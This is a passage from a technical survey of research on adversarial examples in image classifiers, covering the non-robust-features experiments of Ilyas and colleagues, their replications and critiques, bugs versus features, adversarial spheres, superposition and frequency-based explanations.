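For a network trained on the fixed-target set, an ordinary photograph of a dog contains conflicting cues. The shape suggests "frog", since all the dogs in training had that label, while the non-robust features suggest "dog". Scoring the network's answers against shifted labels (frog for dog, deer for cat and so on) shows how often it followed the shape. The network of Ilyas and colleagues gave the correct label for 43.7% of test pictures, the shifted label for 16.2%, and some other label for the remaining 40%, which suggests that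 the conflicting cues often disrupted its classification.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the same two sets by attacking an adversarially trained classifier. A change of size 0.5 seldom alters such a classifier's answer, so the perturbations should contain few non-robust features. With fixed targets, the new network got only 5.8% of ordinary test pictures right and gave the shifted label for 65.5%, because it had learned from the shapes. This result rules out the possibility that some part of the procedure other than the perturbations, such as the relabelling, teaches a network the correct classes.

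With random targets, the control network still reached 25.2%, more than guessing would give. (These are scores at the end of training, and both control networks had been more accurate earlier on. Ilyas and colleagues had no fair way to stop at the best moment, since any pictures they held back for checking would come from the altered set and have wrong labels too.)

### Replications

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper by invited researchers. Goh and Nakkiran had each written their own version of the experiment. Both were sceptical at first, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). But Goh reproduced the random-target and fixed-target results for L2 attacks, and Nakkiran reproduced the fixed-target result for L2 and L∞ attacks. Nakkiran found the effect easy to obtain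 and not at all sensitive to the settings. None of the commenters reported a failed replication.

Nakkiran also scored his networks against both sets of labels, so his results add to the original ones. He used a smaller network (ResNet-18), ten steps of PGD instead of a hundred, and a much looser L2 limit of 2.5, or between 11 and 12 levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly.

| Fixed-target experiment | Size limit | Correct label | Shifted label |
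|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | L2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, attacking a robust classifier | L2, 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran | L2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | L∞, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |

His networks beat guessing under both kinds of attack, which confirms the main finding. The evidence for a preference for non-robust features is much weaker. The preference shrank to a few points in his L2 version, and in his L∞ version the network followed the shapes more often than the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues replied by citing their own figures as evidence that networks learn the non-robust association better than the robust one. Which association networks learn better seems to depend on the attack and the settings.

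More recent studies have found the same main effect. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* shows that the effect is not limited to small pictures of animals and vehicles. It extends the random-target experiment to five collections of medical images, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. On tissue slides in nine classes, the new network reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a network trained on the ordinary images. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

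Nakkiran also noticed that the fixed-target result implies a way to sabotage a classifier. In the fixed-target set, birds carry the non-robust pattern for "cat" and the label "cat". Moving every label back by one class means the birds are labelled "bird" again but keep the cat pattern. Anyone who inspected this training set would see normal pictures with correct labels. Only the class names have changed, though, so a network trained on the set will learn just as well that the cat pattern means "bird". Based on the figures of Ilyas and colleagues, it would give 43.7% of ordinary test pictures the label of the preceding class, for example calling cats "birds" and dogs "deer".

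### Could faint robust cues explain the result?

A small change can shift a robust feature slightly, though it can't reverse one. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new network might be learning from these shifts, in which case its accuracy would come from robust features rather than non-robust ones.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can move it by 0.1. The feature is robust, because a shift of 0.1 cannot change its sign. In a random-target set, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats that the attacker has pushed up to 1.1, and half are dogs pushed up to −0.9, so their average is 0.1. The pictures labelled "dog" are cats at 0.9 and dogs at −1.1, with an average of −0.1. The random labels have removed the original correlation between feature and label, and the attack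 has introduced a weak one in the same direction. A linear classifier trained on this set gives the feature a positive weight, which is enough to classify every ordinary photograph correctly.

The same attack does not have this effect on a fixed-target set. Every picture labelled "cat" is now a dog with a feature value of −0.9, and every picture labelled "dog" is a cat with a value of 0.9. The feature is strongly negatively correlated with the label, so a classifier that learned from it would get every ordinary photograph wrong.

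To measure the leakage, Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums, one for each class, as features. Because these sums are linear, he could confirm by calculation that they are robust to changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on each altered set, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary pictures. It got 23.5% right after training on random targets and 6.81% after training on fixed ones.

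Goh concluded that robust features explain at least 23.5 points of the accuracy on the random-target set. He compared this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. His test used CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3%. Guessing accounts for 10 points of each CIFAR-10 figure, so his ten features recover 13.5 of the roughly 53 points above chance, or about a quarter. This is only a lower bound, as Goh stressed, because more complicated robust features may also leak. Such leakage probably also explains the 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got with random targets when they attacked a robust classifier.

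The random-target figures are therefore hard to attribute, as are the medical results, because that study used only random targets. The fixed-target result is much stronger evidence for non-robust features. Goh's 6.81% is below chance, as expected if robust features teach the wrong classes. His test covers only linear features, but the control experiment, where the attacked classifier was a robust deep network, gave a similar 5.8%. Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target set partly because they foresaw this problem.

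### Is the new network just copying the old one?

In *distillation*, researchers train one network to imitate another by training it on the other's answers. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are an indirect form of distillation. A trained network was used to make every example, so information about that network leaks into the new training set, and the new network partly reconstructs the old one. If this is right, the effect should not depend on the perturbations, so Wallace tried to produce it without them.

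He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, so it reached only 63.1% accuracy on the test pictures. He ran it on all 50,000 training pictures, replaced their labels with its predictions, and discarded every picture it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered pictures, all mislabelled. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these classified 49.7% of the ordinary test pictures correctly.

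In a second demonstration, Wallace trained a network to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 99.1% accuracy, and ran it on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The network's only possible outputs were digits, so it might label a dress "8". He then trained a new network only on the clothing pictures with these labels, and it correctly classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits.

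A third example uses two-dimensional data. Wallace scattered 32 random points in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network to classify all of them. He then moved each point by up to 0.12 in each coordinate, so that the network's answer changed, and labelled the point with that new, wrong answer. A new network trained on the moved points classified 23 of the original 32 correctly, and its boundary loosely resembled the first network's. Neither network had a real pattern to find, since the original labels were random.

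Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, because their experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. Only features can pass between them, they argued, which was their own hypothesis. Those features must also be useful on real photographs, or the new network would do badly on them. They thought Wallace's first experiment worked similarly. A mediocre classifier may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so mislabel a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on its mistakes learns the same association, which is often correct.

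They also disputed that a new network can reconstruct an old one whenever it has enough examples of the old one's answers. That holds for simple classifiers, such as a straight line between two groups of points, which a few examples can determine, but it does not necessarily hold for deep networks. They cited a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers to random noise. Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples are also consistent with the first network's answers, but a network trained on them learns almost nothing about ordinary photographs.

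Wallace is right that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations, so success with mislabelled pictures is not enough to show that non-robust features are involved. The green backgrounds in the frog example are about as robust as a feature can be. But his experiments differ from the fixed-target experiment in where the information about the first network is stored. In Wallace's sets it is in the labels, because which horses were labelled "frog" depended on what the first network had learned. In the fixed-target set the labels follow a rule that requires no network, and every bird is labelled "cat" whatever its background. The first network can therefore influence the new one only through the perturbations, none of which is larger than 0.5. If the new network has copied something, it is a sensitivity to small patterns that also predicts the class of new photographs. The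 process can reasonably be called distillation, but what it distils still fits the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

### What a perturbation contains

For simple networks, theorists have worked out how this information gets into the perturbations. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1, on training pictures that are nearly at right angles to each other when one treats them as lists of numbers. After long training, such a network classifies a new picture z by the sign of

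$$f(z)=\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle$$

Here the x_n are the training pictures, the y_n are their labels, and the λ_n are positive weights. The term ⟨x_n, z⟩ measures how similar x_n and z are by multiplying them value by value and adding up the products. The network therefore compares z with every training picture and takes a weighted vote.

The best way to raise or lower f is to add or subtract the sum of all the λ_n y_n x_n, shrunk to the permitted size ε. So each perturbation is a faint blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted. It looks like noise because it superimposes thousands of pictures. When a second network trains on pictures with these perturbations and new labels t_n, it classifies z by the sign of

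$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\,t_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\left\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}$$

where the λ′_n are the second network's own positive weights. The first term is what the second network learns from the mislabelled pictures themselves. The second term is a scaled copy of the original classifier.

If the new labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test picture that slightly resembles all N training pictures, the first term is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of values in a picture, and the second term, the copy of the original classifier, is of order d/√N. With 10,000 training pictures, the second term is therefore about a hundred times larger, up to constant factors, and the second network gives the picture the same label as the first would. If the test picture closely resembles a few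 training pictures and hardly resembles the rest, the wrong labels of those few can determine the second network's output.

Kumano and colleagues also added the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. This removes another possible source of leakage, such as a frog picture labeled "horse" that has a horse in the background. Networks trained on the altered noise could classify natural pictures accurately, although their training data contained none.

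In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same three researchers dropped the assumption about right angles and proved similar results for any distribution of data. Their proof requires the network's width to grow with the square of d, which would mean millions of units in one layer for CIFAR-10. In their experiments on artificial data, a width of about 100 was enough. They also report 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on adversarial examples that all have wrong labels, compared with the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues got with random targets.

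These proofs explain the random-target result better than the fixed-target one. With fixed targets, every label is systematically wrong, so the contributions of the mislabelled pictures add up against the copied classifier instead of cancelling. Here Kumano and colleagues had to assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features, which is much of what the fixed-target experiment is supposed to show. They also do not consider whether the blend of training pictures in a perturbation is robust or non-robust. The theory establishes that perturbations contain information about the classes, but the evidence that this information is fragile so far comes from the experiments.

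### How much an ordinary classifier relies on non-robust features

The accuracies of 63.3% and 43.7% do not show how much of an ordinary classifier's 95.3% accuracy comes from non-robust features. In ordinary photographs the robust and non-robust features agree, and a network can learn from both. In the altered sets the robust features no longer help, so the results show only how well a network can do when it has to rely on the non-robust ones. PGD also pushes each picture as far towards the target class as the limit allows, which may make the non-robust patterns stronger and easier to learn than they are in ordinary photographs.

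The collapse of ordinary classifiers under attack does not show how much they rely on non-robust features either, because a classifier can be completely fragile and still get most of its everyday accuracy from robust ones. Suppose that on a typical cat picture the robust features contribute 9 points to the score for "cat" and the non-robust features contribute 1, and that the classifier answers "cat" whenever the total is above zero. Without the non-robust features, the total would be 9 and the answer would still be right. But if an attacker can lower the non-robust part by 20 points, the total drops to −10 and the classifier fails.

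Ilyas and colleagues addressed the question more directly with another training set, in which they tried to keep only the features that a robust classifier uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a partly robust network. They also stated that their results do not exclude other causes of adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues repeated this in their replies, because many readers had taken the paper's title to mean that adversarial examples are never bugs. The paper's narrower claim is that correcting the other faults of classifiers will not make them robust as long as they are free to learn useful features that happen to be fragile.

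### Why adversarial examples transfer

If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, networks trained separately on similar photographs will tend to learn some of the same ones. A perturbation that adds a non-robust pattern associated with cats will then mislead any network that has learned that pattern. This would explain why networks trained on separate halves of a collection share weaknesses. It would also explain why they tend to give the same wrong answer, since the pattern that PGD adds belongs to a particular class.

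Ilyas and colleagues derived a prediction from this account. Some network designs should be better than others at learning the non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses. Those designs should learn more from a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50, and ordinarily trained networks of the same designs should misclassify the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often. They trained five designs on the fixed-target set and, separately, attacked ordinarily trained networks of each design with examples made for the ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher after training on the fixed-target set were also more vulnerable to the attack. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison, counting an attack as successful only if the attacked network gave the class that the attacker wanted, and found the same relation.

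The comparison covers only five designs, and it doesn't show whether networks share these features because the data contain them or because people build networks in similar ways. Nakkiran's replication allows another comparison that uses only ResNet-18. His L2 examples made a freshly trained network give the attacker's chosen class 82.5% of the time, and his L∞ examples did so 52.1% of the time. A new network trained on the L2 examples also reached higher accuracy on ordinary pictures, 33.2% against 23.7% for the L∞ examples. This result is in the predicted direction, but it is only weak support because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

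Networks probably have fewer non-robust features in common than Ilyas and colleagues suggested when they wrote that any two models are likely to learn similar ones. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that the features of ordinary networks, even ones of similar design, do not necessarily overlap much. An attacker who wants an unknown network to give a particular wrong answer does much better by making the adversarial examples on a slightly robust network, whose features other networks are more likely to share. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), adversarial examples also transfer poorly between networks trained by different methods, such as with and without labels.

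The explanation needs only partial overlap, because an attack can succeed with only some shared patterns, and attacks often fail. It also implies that adversarial examples that fool only one network should contain little that a new network could learn from. Crawford and colleagues used a method of Nakkiran's to make training sets from such examples. The accuracy of the new networks fell from 62.0% to 11.3% with random targets and from 33.4% to 7.8% with fixed targets.

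## Fragile boundaries without non-robust features

Non-robust features explain why one adversarial example can fool many networks, but an attacker might also exploit a quirk of a single trained network. Engstrom and colleagues describe these possibilities as two worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples are *bugs*, because the classifier has given a large weight to a property that doesn't help it classify new photographs, and an attacker can change the answer by slightly altering that property. In World 2, they are *features*, because the attacker alters a pattern that does predict the category.

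In World 1, researchers could make classifiers robust by removing faults such as overfitting. In World 2, even a classifier without such faults would be fragile if it used every pattern that predicts the label. The fixed-target experiment is strong evidence for World 2, but Nakkiran argued that we are in both worlds.

### Examples that fool only one network

To show this, Nakkiran needed adversarial examples without any patterns of the target class, which ordinary PGD doesn't reliably produce. When PGD pushes a picture of a dog towards "airplane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. He therefore trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, starting each from different random weights, and changed PGD so that each step lowers

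$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

This sum is low only if the attacked network f gives the wrong class the attacker wants while the other ten networks still give the correct class y. Nakkiran then tried the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them. He also built fixed-target training sets from the examples and tested the resulting networks on ordinary pictures.

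| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct label after training | Shifted label after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools its own target almost as often as PGD does, but it fools hardly any other network. Networks trained on its examples learn to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, much as the control networks of Ilyas and colleagues did. Nakkiran writes that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". The new attack succeeds on nearly every picture in CIFAR-10, so almost all of them must lie close to a bug of the attacked network.

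His examples may still contain some features. His method favors any change that makes the ten extra networks more confident that a dog is a dog. Some perturbations could therefore combine a little airplane pattern with some extra dog pattern, and fool f only because f weighs the two differently from the other networks. Even then, the mistake would be specific to f.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also invented a category in which fragile patterns carry no information of their own. His pictures are the size of those in CIFAR-10 and are either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1. He added random noise of up to 0.1 to each value and gave 10% of the pictures the wrong label. A classifier that adds up the pixel values recognises every picture correctly, even if an attacker shifts each value by 0.9, which is almost enough to turn white into mid-grey.

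He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. Shifting each pixel value by 0.01, little more than one level on the usual scale from 0 to 255, then changed the network's answer on almost every test picture.

The failure needs both the wrong labels and the noise. If all the labels are correct, the network can fit them using brightness alone. Without noise, all the white pictures are identical, so no classifier could call some of them white and others black. With both, the network can memorise the thousand or so mislabelled pictures by their noise, and its answer then has to change over very short distances. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, before it had memorised the mislabelled pictures.

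In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this. Suppose that the pictures of each class all lie within a distance ρ of some centre, and that the training set contains at least one mislabelled picture of each class. Any two pictures of a class are then at most 2ρ apart, so every picture lies within 2ρ of a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits all the training labels gets the mislabelled picture wrong, so an attacker who can change a picture by up to 2ρ can always fool it. For the squares, ρ is 0.1, and the theorem's formula requires only about 106 training pictures for 99% certainty.

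But the theorem guarantees failure only for shifts of 0.2, and the ResNet-18 failed at a twentieth of that. A classifier could memorise the wrong labels and change its answer only on those exact pictures. So the wrong labels made some fragility unavoidable, but the network became far more fragile than necessary because of how it fitted them.

Real datasets also contain wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found some in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by looking at the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong. They also found that removing wrong labels does not make networks robust, so these labels are unlikely to be the main reason that classifiers confuse cats and dogs. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the theorem to a much wider range of data, but its experiments suggest that the labelling mistakes people naturally make do less harm than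 random ones.

### Two spheres

The two concentric spheres show a similar failure with no wrong labels. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*) used spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A point's class depends only on its distance from the centre. The attack keeps that distance fixed, so an altered point still belongs to its original class however far it moves.

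An ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network makes it possible to see what went wrong. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates z, it assigns a point to the inner sphere if

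$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2<1$$

The squares z_i² add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if every α lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. Training on unlimited data put every α in this range. With a million training points, at least 325 of the 500 α values fell outside it, although the estimated error rate was at most about one in a hundred billion.

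Suppose that half of the α values are 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so all of them are wrong. A random point spreads its length fairly evenly over the axes, so the network in effect averages the α values. It computes about 0.8 for a point on the inner sphere and 1.35 for one on the outer, both on the correct side of 1. The approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use puts the error rate below one in a trillion. But if a point on the inner sphere has more than three quarters of its squared length along the axes with the value 1.2, the sum exceeds 1 and the network puts the point on the wrong sphere. Turning a typical point 15 degrees toward those axes, a distance of 0.26, is enough to reach the region where this happens.

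The averaging works because there are many axes. The attack on the two-layer network found no errors when there were fewer than 100 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, in high dimensions, if a classifier gets even a small share of the inner sphere wrong, most points on that sphere are close to an error, wherever the errors are. In 500 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises that limit to only about 0.21.

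The other factors are limited data and a loss that measures average performance. Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with every α value correct and continued training. The average loss went down, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training had made the network more confident on typical points but wrong on some rare ones.

A different method avoids the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links points that are closer together than a threshold just above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so the inner points form one tightly linked group while the outer points remain isolated. This gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The category was therefore learnable, and the usual training method failed to learn it. (It helps that the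 spheres suit this method so well. Nobody has a similar distance rule for cats and dogs.)

The spheres are a less pure example than the squares, though. The sum of the squared coordinates along only half of the axes also predicts the class almost perfectly. If attackers may change a point's length, they can make this partial sum predict the other class with a change of about 0.11, compared with 0.15 for the full length. When the limit on changes is between these two values, the partial sum is a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, so some of the network's fragility could count as reliance on such features.

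The geometry of real pictures seems to constrain errors less than the geometry of the spheres does. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so a small error rate on MNIST doesn't by itself force errors to be that close.

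### Fragility that networks share

Both examples depend on a shortage of good data, but a classifier can be fragile even when data are plentiful and correctly labelled. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data in k well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. In d dimensions, the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. They proved that a two-layer network trained in very small steps classifies new points accurately but is fragile, even though a robust two-layer network exists.

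*Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes this to hidden units that learn a weighted average of many cluster centres instead of a single one. Averaging makes a network easier to attack. For example, a network might add up a point's similarity to all the centres of one class and subtract its similarity to all the centres of the other. An attacker can then move the point slightly towards every centre of the opposite class and slightly away from every centre of its own. The effects of these k small moves on the score add up, but their combined length grows only with √k because they are at right angles. The attacker therefore needs a change of about √(d/k). With 100 clusters this is about 0.1√d, whereas a boundary halfway between the centres would withstand a change of about 0.7√d.

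The change that Frei and colleagues construct depends only on the distribution of the data, so it works on different points and on different networks trained in this way. It would therefore not count as a bug under Nakkiran's test. Yet the cluster centres are robust patterns that are enough to classify the data, and the fragility comes from how training combines them.

Networks may also share a weakness because they represent more concepts than they have dimensions. In this situation, called *superposition*, the directions that stand for different concepts overlap, so activating one partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this with artificial data for which they could calculate the true class after any change. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000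 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes PGD made closely matched those predicted from the overlaps.

These attacks transferred more often when the data had stronger correlations. Without correlations, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. Transfer is evidence that two networks share a weakness, but that weakness need not be a fragile pattern that predicts the label.

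It is less clear how much superposition matters in practice. When Stevinson and colleagues forced an image classifier to represent the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, although strong regularisation, which discourages large weights, could raise it in networks with ample capacity. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the idea that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that adversarial training reduces superposition in small artificial networks, and they saw indirect signs of the same effect in ResNet-18. But they could not vary superposition directly in a real network, which a convincing test would require.

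### How often attacks use bugs

Nakkiran showed that bugs exist, but he had to alter PGD to find them. Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary PGD uses them. For each attacked network they trained four more of the same design from different random weights and averaged their answers. They then compared the averaged answer f̃ for the original picture x with the one for the altered picture x′:

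$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary pictures of the two classes}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if the two answers give every class the same probability and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the usual distance between the answers for, say, ordinary images of a dog and a cat. A score near 0 means the change barely affected the other four networks, so Crawford and colleagues call the example an *adversarial bug*. A score of 1 means the change affected them as much as replacing the dog with a real cat would.

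For a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, they found the following scores among the attacks that succeeded:

| L∞ limit | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Score below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Score below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Network's accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

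If scores below 0.10 count as bugs, the weakest attack mostly uses bugs, and attacks at the common limit of 8/255 almost never do. The cutoff is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds. On photographs of house numbers, they found that 34.7% of successful attacks at a limit of 3/255 scored below 0.10, close to the CIFAR-10 figure. They did not report a weaker attack on that dataset, so the claim that weak attacks *mostly* use bugs rests on one attack strength on one dataset.

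The bugs still exist at higher limits, and Nakkiran found them at 8/255 for nearly every picture. But PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class after the answer changes. A higher limit lets it add patterns that the other networks also recognise, even where a bug would have been enough. The table therefore describes the changes PGD makes within each limit, which may be more than an attacker needs.

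The score also has the same weakness as transfer evidence. All five networks have the same design, training data and training method, so a fault that training produces every time would count as a feature. Retraining tests more directly whether a perturbation contains something predictive. When Crawford and colleagues trained a new network on examples made to have low scores, it learned almost nothing from them.

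### Bugs and sharp minima

Bugs are also easy to disturb. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples with a perturbation limit of 16/255, some with ordinary PGD and some with Nakkiran's method, which produces examples that don't transfer. They then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked network still gave the attacker's class for 95.1% of the PGD examples, but for only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, and it returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the latter. The attacks had not been designed to survive random rotation, so this doesn't make it a reliable defence.

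The altered pictures also differ in the loss around them. Small random changes to a bug quickly raise the loss for the wrong class, so the bug sits at a *sharp minimum*. Around examples with high scores, the loss is about as flat as around ordinary photographs.

This suggested a way to remove bugs selectively. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It does not alter the pictures. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that SAM makes networks somewhat more robust without lowering their ordinary accuracy. According to Crawford and colleagues, the paper suggests that SAM may encourage networks to learn more robust features.

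Crawford and colleagues found a different explanation, in which SAM removed many of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before. With SAM, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at a limit of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. The smallest change that altered the features enough to fool the network had an average L2 norm of 0.38 both with and without SAM, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

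These results support Engstrom and colleagues' 2019 reply to Nakkiran, which accepted that his examples were real bugs but argued that fixing bugs would still leave attackers the non-robust features. When attacks were limited to 1/255, SAM raised the network's accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 5/255, accuracy was 0.7% with or without SAM.

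## What non-robust features are in real images

The relabelling experiments show that faint patterns in photographs predict the category, but not what those patterns are. They could come from the animals and objects, as the texture of fur does, or from the way people collected the photographs, for instance if most of the cat pictures came from one kind of camera. Or a particular training method could single them out from the many patterns that happen to predict a label.

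### Fine detail

Any picture is a sum of ripples of light and dark. Broad ripples (low frequencies) make up the large areas of colour, and narrow ones (high frequencies) make up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A *high-pass filter* removes the broad ripples, and a *low-pass filter* removes the narrow ones.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. When only the finest detail (the highest spatial frequencies) was left, the photographs looked almost blank to people, but the networks still picked the right one of ImageNet's thousand categories about half the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When only the coarsest patterns (the lowest spatial frequencies) were left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, and the networks got more than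 30% right.

The fine detail is so faint that people miss it. Yin and colleagues had to increase the contrast of the filtered pictures to show it to readers. Faintness would also make such a pattern non-robust. Most of the strength of a natural photograph is in its broad ripples. An attacker with a fixed L2 limit can add the same amount to any ripple, and an amount that hardly affects a broad ripple may be enough to reverse a narrow one. Yin and colleagues thought their invisible patterns were probably related to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

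Their filtered networks had only fine detail to learn from, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks use it when broader patterns are also available. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) gives some evidence that they do. When a low-pass filter removed nearly all the fine detail from CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary network classified only 18.6% correctly. A network trained with a penalty that steered it towards broad ripples got 78.3% right on the same pictures. The filtered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the ordinary network could not use it. It may have failed partly because it had never seen such blurred pictures. On larger photographs with a milder filter, the ordinary network lost only about 7%.

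Attacks show a similar pattern. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations that fool an ordinary network contain more high frequencies than those that fool an adversarially trained one. When they added ripples of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

But some non-robust features must consist of something other than fine detail. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. An ordinary network's useful features were spread over coarse and fine patterns on CIFAR-10 but were mostly coarse on SVHN. Small changes fool networks on SVHN too, which fine detail alone would not explain.

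### Small parts of visible patterns

Fine detail can also belong to things that people do look at, such as a cat's whiskers. Springer and colleagues distinguished three types of feature:

- *Type A* features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- *Type B* features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of the dog's nose, which may mean nothing to people on their own.
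- *Type C* features are non-robust and respond to accidents of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible dog.

To find out whether networks learn Type B features, they took networks that rely on non-robust features and tested them on pictures that should contain only robust ones. They trained the networks on random-target and fixed-target sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues. To make each test picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until a robust classifier's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to a particular photograph, such as one of a dog. In theory, the rebuilt picture contains the features the robust classifier uses to recognise that dog and no other sign of it.

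The figures below are for images rebuilt with a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.5 in L2 norm. ImageNet-9 has the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | CIFAR-10, rebuilt test | ImageNet-9, ordinary test | ImageNet-9, rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 69.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Random targets | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
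| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |
| Guessing among the classes | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

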